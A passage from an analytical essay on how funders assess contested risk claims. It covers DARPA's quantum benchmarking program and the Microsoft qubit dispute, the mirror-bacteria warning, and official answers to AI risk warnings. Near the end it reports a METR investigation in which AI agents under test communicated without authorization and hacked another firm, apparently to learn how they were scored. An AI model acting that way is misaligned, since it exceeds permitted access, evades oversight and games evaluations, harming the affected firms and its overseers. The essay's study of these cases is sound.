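The contractors on the team may not have ties to any company in the program or to its direct competitors. DARPA also forbids its support contractors from doing research for the agency. A company that enters must disclose any support work it did for DARPA in the previous year and explain how it will prevent a conflict of interest, although DARPA can grant waivers. DARPA was much less strict with hafnium, when it paid people who had coauthored the original claim to test it.

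Most people who can evaluate a quantum computer have built careers in the field, so they have an interest in a favorable verdict, which helps the whole field attract money. DARPA needs these experts, but it could add outside reviewers, such as specialists in ordinary supercomputing, who have less to gain.

### A fixed standard

DARPA says that QBI is not a competition. It judges each design against the same standard, so it does not have to pick a winner if every design is hopeless. According to DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025), "multiple, single, or even no participants" may turn out to have a path to a useful machine.

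The fixed standard also keeps DARPA from backing a company just because it is ahead. No type of qubit dominates the field, and the company with the most qubits this year may have a design that it cannot scale up. DARPA says in its *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) 2026 Announcement* (2025) that it will therefore examine the whole path to a useful machine rather than track small improvements to existing ones.

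Competition could return if money runs short, because DARPA's promise to pursue every viable approach depends on available funds. If all six companies now in Stage C received the maximum over three years, they would cost $600 million a year, about 14% of DARPA's 2026 budget.

The standard is rather loose. DARPA defines a utility-scale machine as one whose "computational value exceeds its cost", but the call gives no formula for that value. A weapons designer might pay far more for a simulation than a drug company would, so people could disagree in 2033 about whether a machine had passed. DARPA had a similar problem with its speech program in 1976, when a system met every target but the agency still thought it was of little use.

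### The results so far

DARPA chose 16 companies for Stage A after daylong presentations to a group of American quantum experts (DARPA, 2025). In November 2025 it promoted 11 of them to Stage B. Two of the other five had by then become part of Google and IonQ, which were also in the program, according to Quantum Computing Report.

On October 7, 2026, DARPA moved four companies into Stage C, where they joined the two from the pilot. By then the agency had evaluated more than 20 organizations. Seven companies were in Stage B and two in Stage A.

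| Company in Stage C | Type of qubit | Selected for final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Topological, in superconducting wires | February 2025, through the pilot |
| PsiQuantum | Particles of light on silicon chips | February 2025, through the pilot |
| Atom Computing | Neutral atoms | October 2026 |
| Diraq | Electron spins in silicon | October 2026 |
| IBM | Superconducting circuits | October 2026 |
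| IonQ | Charged atoms held in traps | October 2026 |

Atom Computing joined the pilot in 2023 but did not go on to its second phase. It later re-entered through Stage A and reached the final stage. Letting companies return is good protection against false negatives, since early judgments about an immature technology will often be wrong. DARPA is still looking for new designs and has extended the deadline for Stage A proposals to November 30, 2026.

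### Why DARPA expects someone to succeed

When QBI began, many scientists thought a useful quantum computer was decades away. In DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026), Micah Stoutimore, who had just taken over the program, said it "now seems likely" that someone will build one by 2033. DARPA is slightly more cautious on the program's page, where it estimates that at least one company is more likely than not to succeed.

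DARPA's reason is that the companies face different obstacles. A flaw in IBM's superconducting circuits would not stop IonQ, which uses charged atoms. DARPA can therefore expect at least one company to succeed even if it thinks each one will probably fail. If the six companies in Stage C succeed or fail independently, about an 11% chance for each is enough to make at least one success more likely than not (1 − 0.89^6 = 50.3%). A 20% chance for each raises the figure to about 74%.

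However, some obstacles affect all six companies. DARPA names one: the applications may not be valuable enough. Suppose there is a 40% chance that no application will justify the cost of a machine by 2033, in which case all six would fail. The 74% would then fall to about 44%. The companies are also not entirely independent. Stanciuc (2026), in *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*, reports that Microsoft will help Atom Computing with algorithms and supply it with error-correction codes.

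DARPA hasn't published an exact probability or a calculation, so it's hard to tell how much weight it gives to shared obstacles, though it has far better information than outsiders. DARPA says that regularly replacing program managers helps to challenge assumptions, but the change to Stoutimore brought in little fresh skepticism because Stoutimore had been deputy manager since the program started.

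### The dispute over Microsoft's qubit

Microsoft's claim is the hardest test of DARPA's method because physicists disagree about whether the company's qubit exists. Microsoft uses very thin semiconductor wires, coated with a superconductor and kept very cold. In theory, the electrons in such a wire can act together as Majorana quasiparticles, one at each end. The wire would store information in its parity, which is whether it holds an even or odd number of electrons. Because the two ends share the parity, noise at one spot should be unlikely to change it. A computer made from these "topological" qubits might need much less error correction.

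According to *Microsoft announces an upgrade to its quantum chip* (Howlett, 2026), Microsoft retracted a prominent *Nature* paper in 2021 after outside experts pointed out that flaws in the material could explain the data. In February 2025 the company announced a chip with eight topological qubits. The *Nature* paper published with it showed only that the researchers could read a wire's parity. Ivezic notes that the journal's editors added a statement that the results were not evidence for Majorana states in the devices.

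In June 2026 Microsoft announced a second chip, which uses lead instead of aluminum, and said it aimed to demonstrate practical quantum computing by 2029. *20 Second Parity Lifetime in an InAs--Pb Tetron Device* (2026) reports that the parity now lasts about 20 seconds and can be changed deliberately by injecting an electron. This is progress in engineering, but ordinary states in a wire also have a parity, so a long lifetime does not prove that the qubit is topological.

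Later that month *Nature* published a critique by Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, of the 2025 paper. A topological qubit needs an energy gap, a range of energies in which the wire has no available states. Without one, stray particles can easily disturb the qubit. Microsoft had used an automated procedure to find voltage and magnetic field settings where such a gap seemed to exist, and had then measured the parity there. Legg (2026), in *On the robustness of topological gap detection via transport*, reexamined the electrical measurements behind the procedure. At the settings Microsoft used, he found what looked like many low-energy states and no clear gap. In one device, the same region passed the procedure with one junction setting and failed it with another.

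Legg also found two faults in the computer code. It displayed only the largest region that passed, and it matched positive and negative voltages by their position in a list, although the list was not symmetrical around zero. Once he corrected the code, more regions passed. This matters because a reviewer had asked Microsoft whether the experiment had failed in any region, and the company replied that it had studied the only region that passed within the range it explored. If Microsoft's theory was right, the signal should also have appeared in the other regions, but nobody had looked for it there.

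Microsoft answered in the same issue that the procedure was only a way to tune the device. Its evidence was a different measurement, in which the wire's capacitance jumps between two values in a pattern that repeats as the magnetic field through a loop changes. The company argued that this pattern would fade in a wire without a gap. It had seen the pattern in a second device, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers cut the loop. It said the coding error changed the estimated gap by less than 5 millionths of an electron volt in over 96% of cases, and that the region it had used still passed.

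Microsoft is probably right that the coding error is minor in itself. Its answer about the other regions is weaker. It said those regions lay outside the range it had explored and that testing them all was beyond the study's scope, but a few more measurements could have strengthened its case considerably. Legg also objects that the company first used the gap to justify the parity measurement and now uses the parity measurement to show that the gap existed.

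Even if Microsoft wins this argument, it will not have shown a working qubit. For that, Ivezic explains, the researchers must show that they can both read the qubit's state and control a combination of states. Microsoft's papers convincingly show at most that they can read the state. Sergey Frolov of the University of Pittsburgh, a longtime critic, thinks the 2025 paper probably needs to be retracted. Steven Simon of Oxford, who has no stake in the company, is not certain of Microsoft's interpretation but said "it looks pretty good".

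### A promotion as a defense

Microsoft has used DARPA's judgment to answer its critics. In *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft's 'topological qubit' doesn't hold up* (Howlett, 2026), Chetan Nayak, who leads Microsoft's quantum hardware work, said that DARPA had moved the company into the final phase after independently evaluating its public and private results.

That evaluation was serious. More than 50 experts examined the plans of Microsoft and PsiQuantum, according to IoT World Today. But DARPA (2025) announced the selection on February 6, seven weeks before Legg submitted his critique to *Nature*. The experts may have noticed the same problems as Legg in Microsoft's private data and found good answers to them, but outsiders cannot know. DARPA was also deciding whether the design deserved a full test, which requires much less evidence than deciding that the qubit works.

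The final stage could settle the matter, at least for the government. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *DARPA is about to get close to Microsoft's biggest quantum gamble yet* that Microsoft opened a research center in Maryland in September 2026, where DARPA will have on-site access to the company's newest hardware. The test team could ask the researchers to make the missing measurements while it watches, or make them itself.

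### Findings the public can't see

The public may never learn what the team finds. Under the agreements, DARPA needs a company's written permission to share its design data with anyone other than DARPA staff and the test team. DARPA plans to "aggressively communicate" any success to other federal agencies, but it has made no similar promise to the public.

Some secrecy is necessary, because companies would not hand over their designs if competitors could read them. But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find errors. In the Microsoft dispute, Legg found the coding faults because Microsoft had put its data in a public archive. DARPA could probably publish a list of the tests each company passed or failed without revealing how its machine works.

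DARPA currently announces when a company advances but not when one fails. When a company finishes a stage, DARPA removes it from the list of participants until it signs a contract for the next stage, so the list doesn't show whether a missing company has failed or is still negotiating. Even a company's place on the list can be hard to interpret. Google joined Stage A, which normally takes six months, in September 2025 and was still there in October 2026, although it has some of the best published results on error correction.

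Companies publicize their promotions. IBM (2026) explained in its press release that the experts would determine whether a company can build the machine. Prior (2026) was less careful, putting the company's stock symbol and the maximum possible payment in the headline *IonQ (NYSE: IONQ) Secures Up To $300 Million DARPA Deal*. The defense department valued the new funding for all four companies at about $200 million, an average of $50 million each.

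A promotion is some evidence in a company's favor, but less than such headlines imply. DARPA promoted 11 of the 16 companies it first named for Stage A. Suppose an investor gives a company a 10% chance of success, and DARPA promotes every company that will succeed and half of those that won't. A promotion should then raise the investor's estimate to only about 18%.

### Paying and judging

DARPA also pays the companies it judges. *Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives* (2026) reports that DARPA had invested more than $650 million in them before the new $200 million. Officials who have spent that much might be embarrassed to conclude that nobody can build a useful machine. Their superiors would also prefer a positive finding, since the department's research chief called dominance in quantum technology "a critical priority".

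DARPA can reasonably reply that it pays for designs and tests that would be informative even if every company failed, and that it can stop after any stage. Stage A cost at most $16 million for the first 16 companies, a small price for finding out which ideas were worth a closer look. Paying also gets DARPA access to hardware and data that a company would be unlikely to show an outside critic.

The reply is less convincing for funding that depends on a company's machine being feasible. On the day the department announced the new funding, another of its offices made a conditional commitment to lend PsiQuantum about $150 million for manufacturing and prototypes in the United States. DARPA was still testing whether PsiQuantum's machine could be built. The physics behind PsiQuantum's design is far sounder than the physics behind the hafnium trigger was, and prototypes may help with the testing.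 But a lender that wants to be repaid has a reason to hope for a favorable verdict, and the lending office and DARPA belong to the same department.

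## The warning about mirror bacteria

DARPA can settle its doubts about quantum computers by testing the machines as companies build them. Mirror bacteria don't exist yet, and nobody can safely create them to find out whether they would be catastrophic. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked toward creating mirror bacteria, asked funders not to pay for any attempt to do so. In July 2026 the US government barred federal funding for such attempts.

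### What a mirror organism would be

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Life almost always uses only one form. Its DNA is right-handed, and its proteins are made of left-handed parts. Handedness matters because molecules have to fit together to work. "My left glove won't fit my right hand," Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, explained in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

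A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Its parts would still fit one another, so with suitable food it could grow like an ordinary bacterium. But immune systems detect bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and the viruses that kill bacteria depend on shape too. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) that mirror bacteria might escape both. The researchers could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, though they called their analysis "necessarily uncertain".

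Evolution can't produce such an organism, because it would have to reverse all of a cell's molecules at once, so the danger arises only if someone builds one.

### What public funders had paid for

Chemists at Purdue University raised the concern long before the warning, pointing out in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. Others found the same isolation reassuring. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the geneticist George Church, who later signed the warning, and his coauthor Ed Regis suggested in their book *Regenesis* that mirror life could be a contained system that would not affect other living things.

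In February 2019 the National Science Foundation (NSF) brought together about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists to propose high-risk ideas it could fund. Mirror bacteria were a favorite, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). Adamala told Zimmer (2024) that a mirror cell would be "a second tree of life". In 2019 the NSF awarded $4 million to a team that hoped eventually to make one. The award record (NSF, 2019) describes a future ability to "safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". China's national science foundation and the European Commission also funded research on mirror biology.

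Dillon reported in *Researchers 'Handed' $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis* that the American team would assess the risks and consult a bioethics panel. But John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who attended the 2019 workshop, recalled that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists were there. Chemists and biologists were also largely unaware of each other's progress. Four of the five scientists named in the grant announcement later signed the warning, but none of them had raised the alarm.

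The warning about mirror bacteria came from Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began paying him to study biological dangers, including mirror life. A high-risk funder could reasonably copy this arrangement, since Esvelt's job was to look for risks in other people's projects.

### How the scientists made their case

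In February 2022 Esvelt described his worries over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman found none and took the argument to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists. By early 2024 the group was asking experts to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence.

This was a good way to look for errors, but it can't show how many experts remained unconvinced, because only people who accepted the conclusion would have signed. The 38 authors worked in nine countries and, according to Think Global Health, included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. They published their article in *Science* with a 299-page technical report and briefed the White House, the NSF, the National Institutes of Health and several foreign governments.

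"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" called on governments to forbid research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and on funders to announce that they would not support it. It also recommended preventing anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. It proposed no new limits on most other research with mirror molecules, which can make longer-lasting drugs because the body has trouble breaking them down. Most work on synthetic cells could also continue.

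### What funders and governments did

*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) and *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026) describe most of the early responses.

| Date | Who responded | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | UK Government Office for Science | Held an expert meeting, which favored an international agreement to monitor research on self-replicating mirror cells |
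| 2025 | Signers at a biotechnology conference held 50 years after the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering | Said nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk |
| 2025 | UNESCO's bioethics committee | Recommended a precautionary global moratorium |
| September 2025 | Germany's biological safety commission | Endorsed the authors' recommendations |
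| October 2025 | UKRI, Britain's main public research funder | Added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse |
| November 2025 | Renaissance Philanthropy | Explained why it would not fund research toward mirror organisms |
| February 2026 | A Chinese arms control association and the American Nuclear Threat Initiative | Jointly called for international safeguards |
| March 2026 | The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers | Published a brief on the risks |

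The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation also refused to fund work leading to a mirror microbe. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) found few foreseeable benefits in creating one beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition.

These bodies were not all independent of the people who gave the warning. Those people helped found the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which gets money from Coefficient Giving and Sloan, among others. The fund asked the National Academies to hold a workshop on the subject, and it provides staff support for a policy group at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. These ties fall well short of capture, since the scientists were arguing against a project some of them had wanted to pursue. But a long list of worried institutions is weaker evidence if many of them heard the case from the same people.

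Most of the early responses were only advice. The first broad funding ban came with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026. It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more harmful, and a footnote extends the ban to creating mirror organisms. The ban covers research that merely "seeks" such a result, including early work. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

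The policy has large gaps. It doesn't stop privately funded research, and doing so would take further legislation. It mostly exempts work done purely on computers, and it doesn't specify which components of a mirror organism scientists may make. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write the rules into their grants and contracts.

The NSF has moved from funding work toward mirror bacteria to funding research on their danger. Its grant *Probing the Interactions of Mirror DNA with Cellular Machinery using Cell-Free Systems* supports a study of how mirror DNA affects the machinery of ordinary cells.

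### What the critics say

Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". The authors largely agree, and expect the technology to take 10 to 30 years. James Smith, who runs the Dialogues Fund, told 80,000 Hours that people put the cost at $500 million to $1 billion. The NSF's $4 million was less than 1% of the lower figure. Zhu concludes that a broad moratorium on early research would be premature, while the authors would rather set limits before anyone has a large stake in the research.

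Critics also doubt the danger. David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, thought the *Science* article exaggerated it but found the technical report more reasoned. He wanted more on how the immune system might respond, what makes bacteria harmful, and the many drugs available, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025). Other scientists note that glycans, the sugars that coat cells, occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and that the immune system can recognize both.

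Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh and one of the authors, had a similar doubt at first. He knew that the body can make antibodies against almost any shape, so he asked, "Who cares if it's a mirror?" He changed his mind when he considered the steps that come before antibodies. Immune cells must first detect an invader, and many of the receptors they use are handed. An infection might therefore spread before the body made useful antibodies.

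The paper's argument about drugs is strong for ecosystems and weaker for people. Nobody could treat every wild plant and animal, but the World Health Organization (WHO) expects that a few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria and that scientists could develop new treatments.

The evidence on immunity is much thinner than the headlines suggest. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland that testing whether immune systems would miss mirror bacteria "shouldn't be hard" with a laboratory and some money. Scientists could study reactions to individual mirror molecules without building an organism. These tests would not reproduce a whole infection, but they could show whether the central argument is badly wrong, much as measuring how readily carbon absorbs neutrons let Szilard judge whether his pile was worth building.

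The authors would reconsider if they saw "compelling evidence" that mirror life was safe, but they name no experiment that would provide it. The warning would be easier to test if they had said in advance which results would lower their estimate of the danger, and by how much.

Scientists disagree most about mirror ribosomes, which would be mirror versions of the structures that make a cell's proteins. Adamala would stop there, because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to develop them because they might make medically useful proteins more efficiently than chemistry can, and he sees a large gap between such a tool and a living cell. Fady would prefer that nobody made them, but could accept their use if they were never put into a cell.

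The request has also grown less precise. In slides for the National Academies workshop, the authors opposed funding for "key enabling technologies" as well as mirror life. Read broadly, that phrase could cover a lot of useful chemistry. Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva science-diplomacy foundation GESDA, argued for clear, narrow limits instead, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

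### Why the warning was cheap to heed

Funders could accept the main request with little disruption to anyone's work, because the technology was at least a decade away. BBC Science Focus reported in 2026 that no research group was known to be trying to create mirror organisms. The NSF's grant had ended in August 2023, more than a year before the warning, so the foundation had nothing to cancel. No company was selling mirror bacteria, and chemists could make mirror molecules in other ways.

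The low cost also meant that funders did not have to decide who was right about the danger. Suppose mirror bacteria would cause $10 trillion in damage if they escaped, and giving them up would cost $100 million in lost science and medicine. Giving them up would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an escape by more than one in 100,000. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, ranks mirror life about 382nd among threats to humanity, while Esvelt thinks it could wipe out everything. They could disagree a thousandfold about the probability and still both support a narrow ban.

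Esvelt makes a more sweeping argument, that the risk of losing humanity's whole future "is not worth any small fraction of the economy". Taken literally, that would justify expensive precautions against any imaginable catastrophe, however unlikely. The warning about mirror bacteria deserves more attention than most claims of catastrophe because it explains how the harm would happen, and other scientists can check many of the steps.

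Advanced AI meets only some of these conditions. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so a warning could reach most of the important developers. But those companies have enormous sums at stake, and their customers already depend on the technology. The capability also isn't far off. Sana Zakaria of the research institute RAND Europe told Ireland that with AI "we're now playing catch-up", whereas with mirror life there is still time.

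Some AI dangers could be addressed by a narrow request, such as asking funders not to pay for models designed to help people make weapons. General ability is much harder to restrict this way, because the training that makes a model better at useful work can also make it more dangerous. Scientists can make a mirror protein without making a mirror organism, but AI developers often can't separate useful abilities from dangerous ones.

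The cost also changes how much evidence a funder needs. If a precaution against AI cost $1 trillion and the possible damage were again $10 trillion, the precaution would have to cut the chance of disaster by more than 10 percentage points to be worthwhile. People whose estimates of the danger differ a thousandfold are unlikely to agree on whether it would.

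## How funders and official panels have answered warnings about advanced AI

Warnings about advanced AI are harder to judge than the warning about mirror bacteria, partly because people tend to run several claims together:

- AI may soon match human experts at most intellectual work.
- AI may automate AI research, which would speed up progress further.
- AI systems may act against their developers' intentions.
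- Advanced AI may cause a catastrophe, such as the deaths of much of humanity.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for all of them. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance that AI soon matches experts, a 50% chance that such AI would then escape control, and a 20% chance that the escape would end in catastrophe. The chance of all three is 5%. If new results raise the first figure to 95%, the combined chance rises only to 9.5%. Some of the claims can also be true without the others. A system well below expert level can disobey its developers, and people could use an obedient system to cause a disaster.

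Since 2015, funders have responded to the warnings mostly by paying for research. Official panels have usually discussed them briefly, in surveys of AI as a whole. Few funders or panels have examined the claims one at a time.

### Grants from people who were already worried

The first sizable response came from private donors. The Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, ran a grant program with money from Elon Musk. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced about $7 million for 37 research teams. *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) reports that expert reviewers chose the teams from almost 300 proposals. The average team got about $190,000 for up to three years.

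Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000 of the total. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* explains that its staff had followed the review closely and thought there were more good proposals than Musk's money would cover. The reviewers were judging research plans, so their enthusiasm shows that there was useful work to do but is little evidence of whether the warnings were right.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, published its reasoning in 2016. He defined "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that the risks were very important, that few people were working on them, and that money could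 help.

Neglect is an awkward reason to fund an idea, because people also neglect ideas that are wrong. Cold fusion would have scored well on importance and neglect. But Karnofsky gave a probability and a date, so others could dispute his estimate, and by 2036 they will have some idea whether it was reasonable.

### Reassurance in 2016 and 2017

The White House held workshops on AI in 2016, including one on safety and control, and asked the public for comments. Its report that October agreed with industry experts that general AI, meaning a system about as versatile as a person, was at least decades away. It concluded that worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy, but it also recommended research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had been warning about AI for years, and its *White House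 submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very promising".

Karnofsky's forecast was largely consistent with the White House's, because a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years leaves up to a 90% chance that it takes longer. Karnofsky and the White House differed mainly over how much a one-in-ten chance should change what people do now, which Fermi and Rabi had also argued about in 1939.

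Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100) asked a panel of 17 people how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), covered eight subjects, from transport to entertainment, and found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel thought that machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely to be developed soon and that superhuman robots were probably not possible. Its members, who had no money to give out, called for more AI expertise in government and more research on fairness, security and privacy.

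Critics replied at once in a news article that gotcha! carried. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said some AI researchers considered the claim about superhuman robots too pessimistic. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, agreed that the threat was not imminent but questioned whether the panel was too optimistic. The panel's conclusion was easy to defend because it ruled out only an imminent threat, so even someone who expected serious danger in 2035 could have signed it.

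JASON, the group that had rejected the hafnium bomb in 1999, reported on AI to the Defense Department in January 2017. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2017), JASON described AI as a key part of the Pentagon's plan to keep an advantage over its strongest rivals. JASON distinguished AI in general from artificial general intelligence (AGI), the small field that aimed at human-like versatility. It wrote that to most computer scientists, claims of an existential threat "seem at best uninformed".

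JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* advised the Department of Defense to spend only modestly on AGI because the field was not advancing quickly. It recommended investing in the parts of AI that were advancing quickly and in the engineering needed to make AI systems reliable. Known physics had settled most of the questions about hafnium, but JASON had no comparable theory for AI, so it relied heavily on what most experts believed and on which fields were progressing.

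### Safety programs with public money

The NSF opened a program on safe AI in February 2023. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), its call for proposals, excluded research that would improve safety only as a side effect of better ordinary performance. This rule was sensible because nearly any AI project would qualify as safety research if improving accuracy were enough. The NSF announced awards of $10.9 million, and Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million to the program. The last deadline was in January 2024, and the NSF has since archived the call.

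Britain's high-risk funder, ARIA, made a larger and more unusual investment in *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that relies on mathematical proof. Under its original plan, people would reach a powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checked the AI's proposed actions against a model of the world. ARIA hoped that working examples would persuade governments and companies to allow powerful AI only with such a gatekeeper.

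With software, the method works roughly as follows:

1. Engineers write a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must always or never do.
2. An AI writes the program, along with a proof that it meets the specification.
3. A small program that people already trust checks the proof.

Nobody has to trust the AI, because the checker rejects faulty proofs. A proof covers every case the specification describes, while ordinary tests cover only the cases someone thought of. The specification is the weak point, because a program can be proved to meet it and still do harm if engineers forgot to rule out some harmful behavior.

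ARIA had set aside £18 million, nearly a third of the budget for its Safeguarded AI program, for one nonprofit to develop the machine learning the program needed. In November 2025 it canceled that part shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, the program director, said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought commercial models would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to pay for, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. When he mentioned this, ARIA's technology chief suggested stopping that part immediately.

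In 2026, ARIA dropped a planned call for uses in physical systems such as power grids and moved its focus to cybersecurity. It said that progress had disproved one of its starting assumptions, that developers might keep high-risk models from becoming openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over. She wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, her revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The £18 million went to the proof tools. ARIA says that teams can now apply at any time to build verified software in eight-week cycles, and that a separate team will attack what they build. The program ends in 2027.

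Stopping before the large award was a good use of staged funding, and funders rarely say so plainly which of their assumptions failed. But the program has also moved away from the warning that inspired it, which was about keeping powerful AI under control. It now mostly protects software from attack by people or machines. That problem is more immediate and much easier to test, since testers can attack verified software and see whether it holds. Ammann still lists as an open question whether people will be able to steer the leading models through 2030.

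Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, also funds research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. It set up a £15 million fund for this research in 2025, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 each. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

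The government said then that a second round would open in the summer. The UK AI Security Institute now says on its web page *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and that a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Sixty teams started work through the first round in a field the government calls urgent, but there is no date for another round.

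DARPA started a joint program with the NSF in June 2026. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists 15 research challenges on understanding how AI systems reach decisions, keeping them under control, and making them resistant to attack. One aim is to lay the groundwork for human control over "future, more capable AI systems". Universities will do the research, and the sponsors will revisit the challenges every six months.

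Representatives of the leading AI companies and AI chiefs from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies helped choose the challenges. The companies will also sit on the forum that funds and manages the projects. They know the systems best but have little reason to pick a question whose answer might stop a product. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses from universities. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the forum's website, lists 129 institutions and no active projects.

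### What has happened to each claim

| Claim | Official view in 2016 and 2017 | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI may match human experts | General AI is at least decades away | Strong in mathematics and software, uneven elsewhere |
| AI may automate AI research | Superintelligence should have little effect on policy | Partial |
| AI may act against its developers' intentions | Machines with lasting goals of their own are unlikely soon | It has happened, with real damage |
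| AI may cause a catastrophe | No imminent threat | Untested |

The claim about expert ability has gained the most support. "Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Ammann cites a test in which an earlier model rebuilt a 16,000-line program for biologists, a job estimated to take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

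Computers can check much of this work, which makes it easier to train AI to do it. Success at it doesn't guarantee that AI could run a hospital. Still, an official who relied in 2016 on the estimate of "at least decades" would have been badly unprepared.

JASON was right that the people who called their work AGI were making little progress, but it missed that versatile AI would come out of mainstream deep learning, an area it considered fast-moving. Five months after its report, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models. JASON's advice on reliability has held up much better, and AI Forge is funding similar research nine years later.

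AI now writes much of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, but its results so far, including those on the tests in the next section, do not show that it can replace the researchers.

The best evidence that AI can act against its developers' intentions comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration" (METR, August 2026) examines a case in which OpenAI's agents, during a test, communicated in ways nobody had authorized and broke into another company's systems. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. The AI100 panel had looked for machines with lasting goals of their own, but these agents did not need such goals to do harm.

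The case doesn't show that future systems will seek power or resist being shut down. It is also weak evidence of how often an ordinary assistant would do something similar, because the agents were taking a test of hacking skill.

Nobody can test the claim about catastrophe directly. The absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence against it, partly because earlier systems lacked the abilities needed to cause one. Even if the risk had been 1% a year throughout, ten years without a disaster would have been about 90% likely.

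### Who gains from warnings, and who gains from dismissing them

Some critics think warnings about AI mainly benefit the people who make them. A company that calls its product dangerous also advertises how powerful the product is, and strict rules may shut out rivals that can't afford to comply. Safety researchers often depend on funders who already believe in the danger.

Some funders and their advisers have ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and later went to work for Anthropic. Zico Kolter advises the British alignment fund and is on OpenAI's board. Money from companies may also steer researchers toward making products dependable and away from asking whether anyone should build them.

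But commercial interest can't explain where the warnings came from. The Future of Life Institute chose its first grants five months before OpenAI was founded. People who believe the warnings also don't always exaggerate. Dalrymple designed a £59 million program around the danger, and he still underestimated how fast AI would improve.

Far more money depends on developing AI quickly than on making it safe. The 2015 grants, the NSF awards, Safeguarded AI and the Alignment Project total roughly $130 million, about 3% of one year of DARPA's budget. A delay of a few months could cost a single large AI company more than that. Members of the AI100 panel worked for Microsoft and for Google's parent company, and JASON was advising a department eager to use AI.

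Governments have reasons to hurry too. DARPA tells companies that AI Forge can "expand national security credibility". Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was working out secret safety measures with AI companies while the companies proposed ways to keep their federal contracts. Outsiders can't judge the measures because they are secret, and the officials negotiating them also want the companies' products.

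A speaker's motives are a reason to check a claim more carefully, but they don't determine whether it is true. People are most believable when what they say goes against their own interests. A company's admission that its AI agents broke into another firm deserves more trust than a promise that its next model will change the world or an assurance that its safeguards are fine.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

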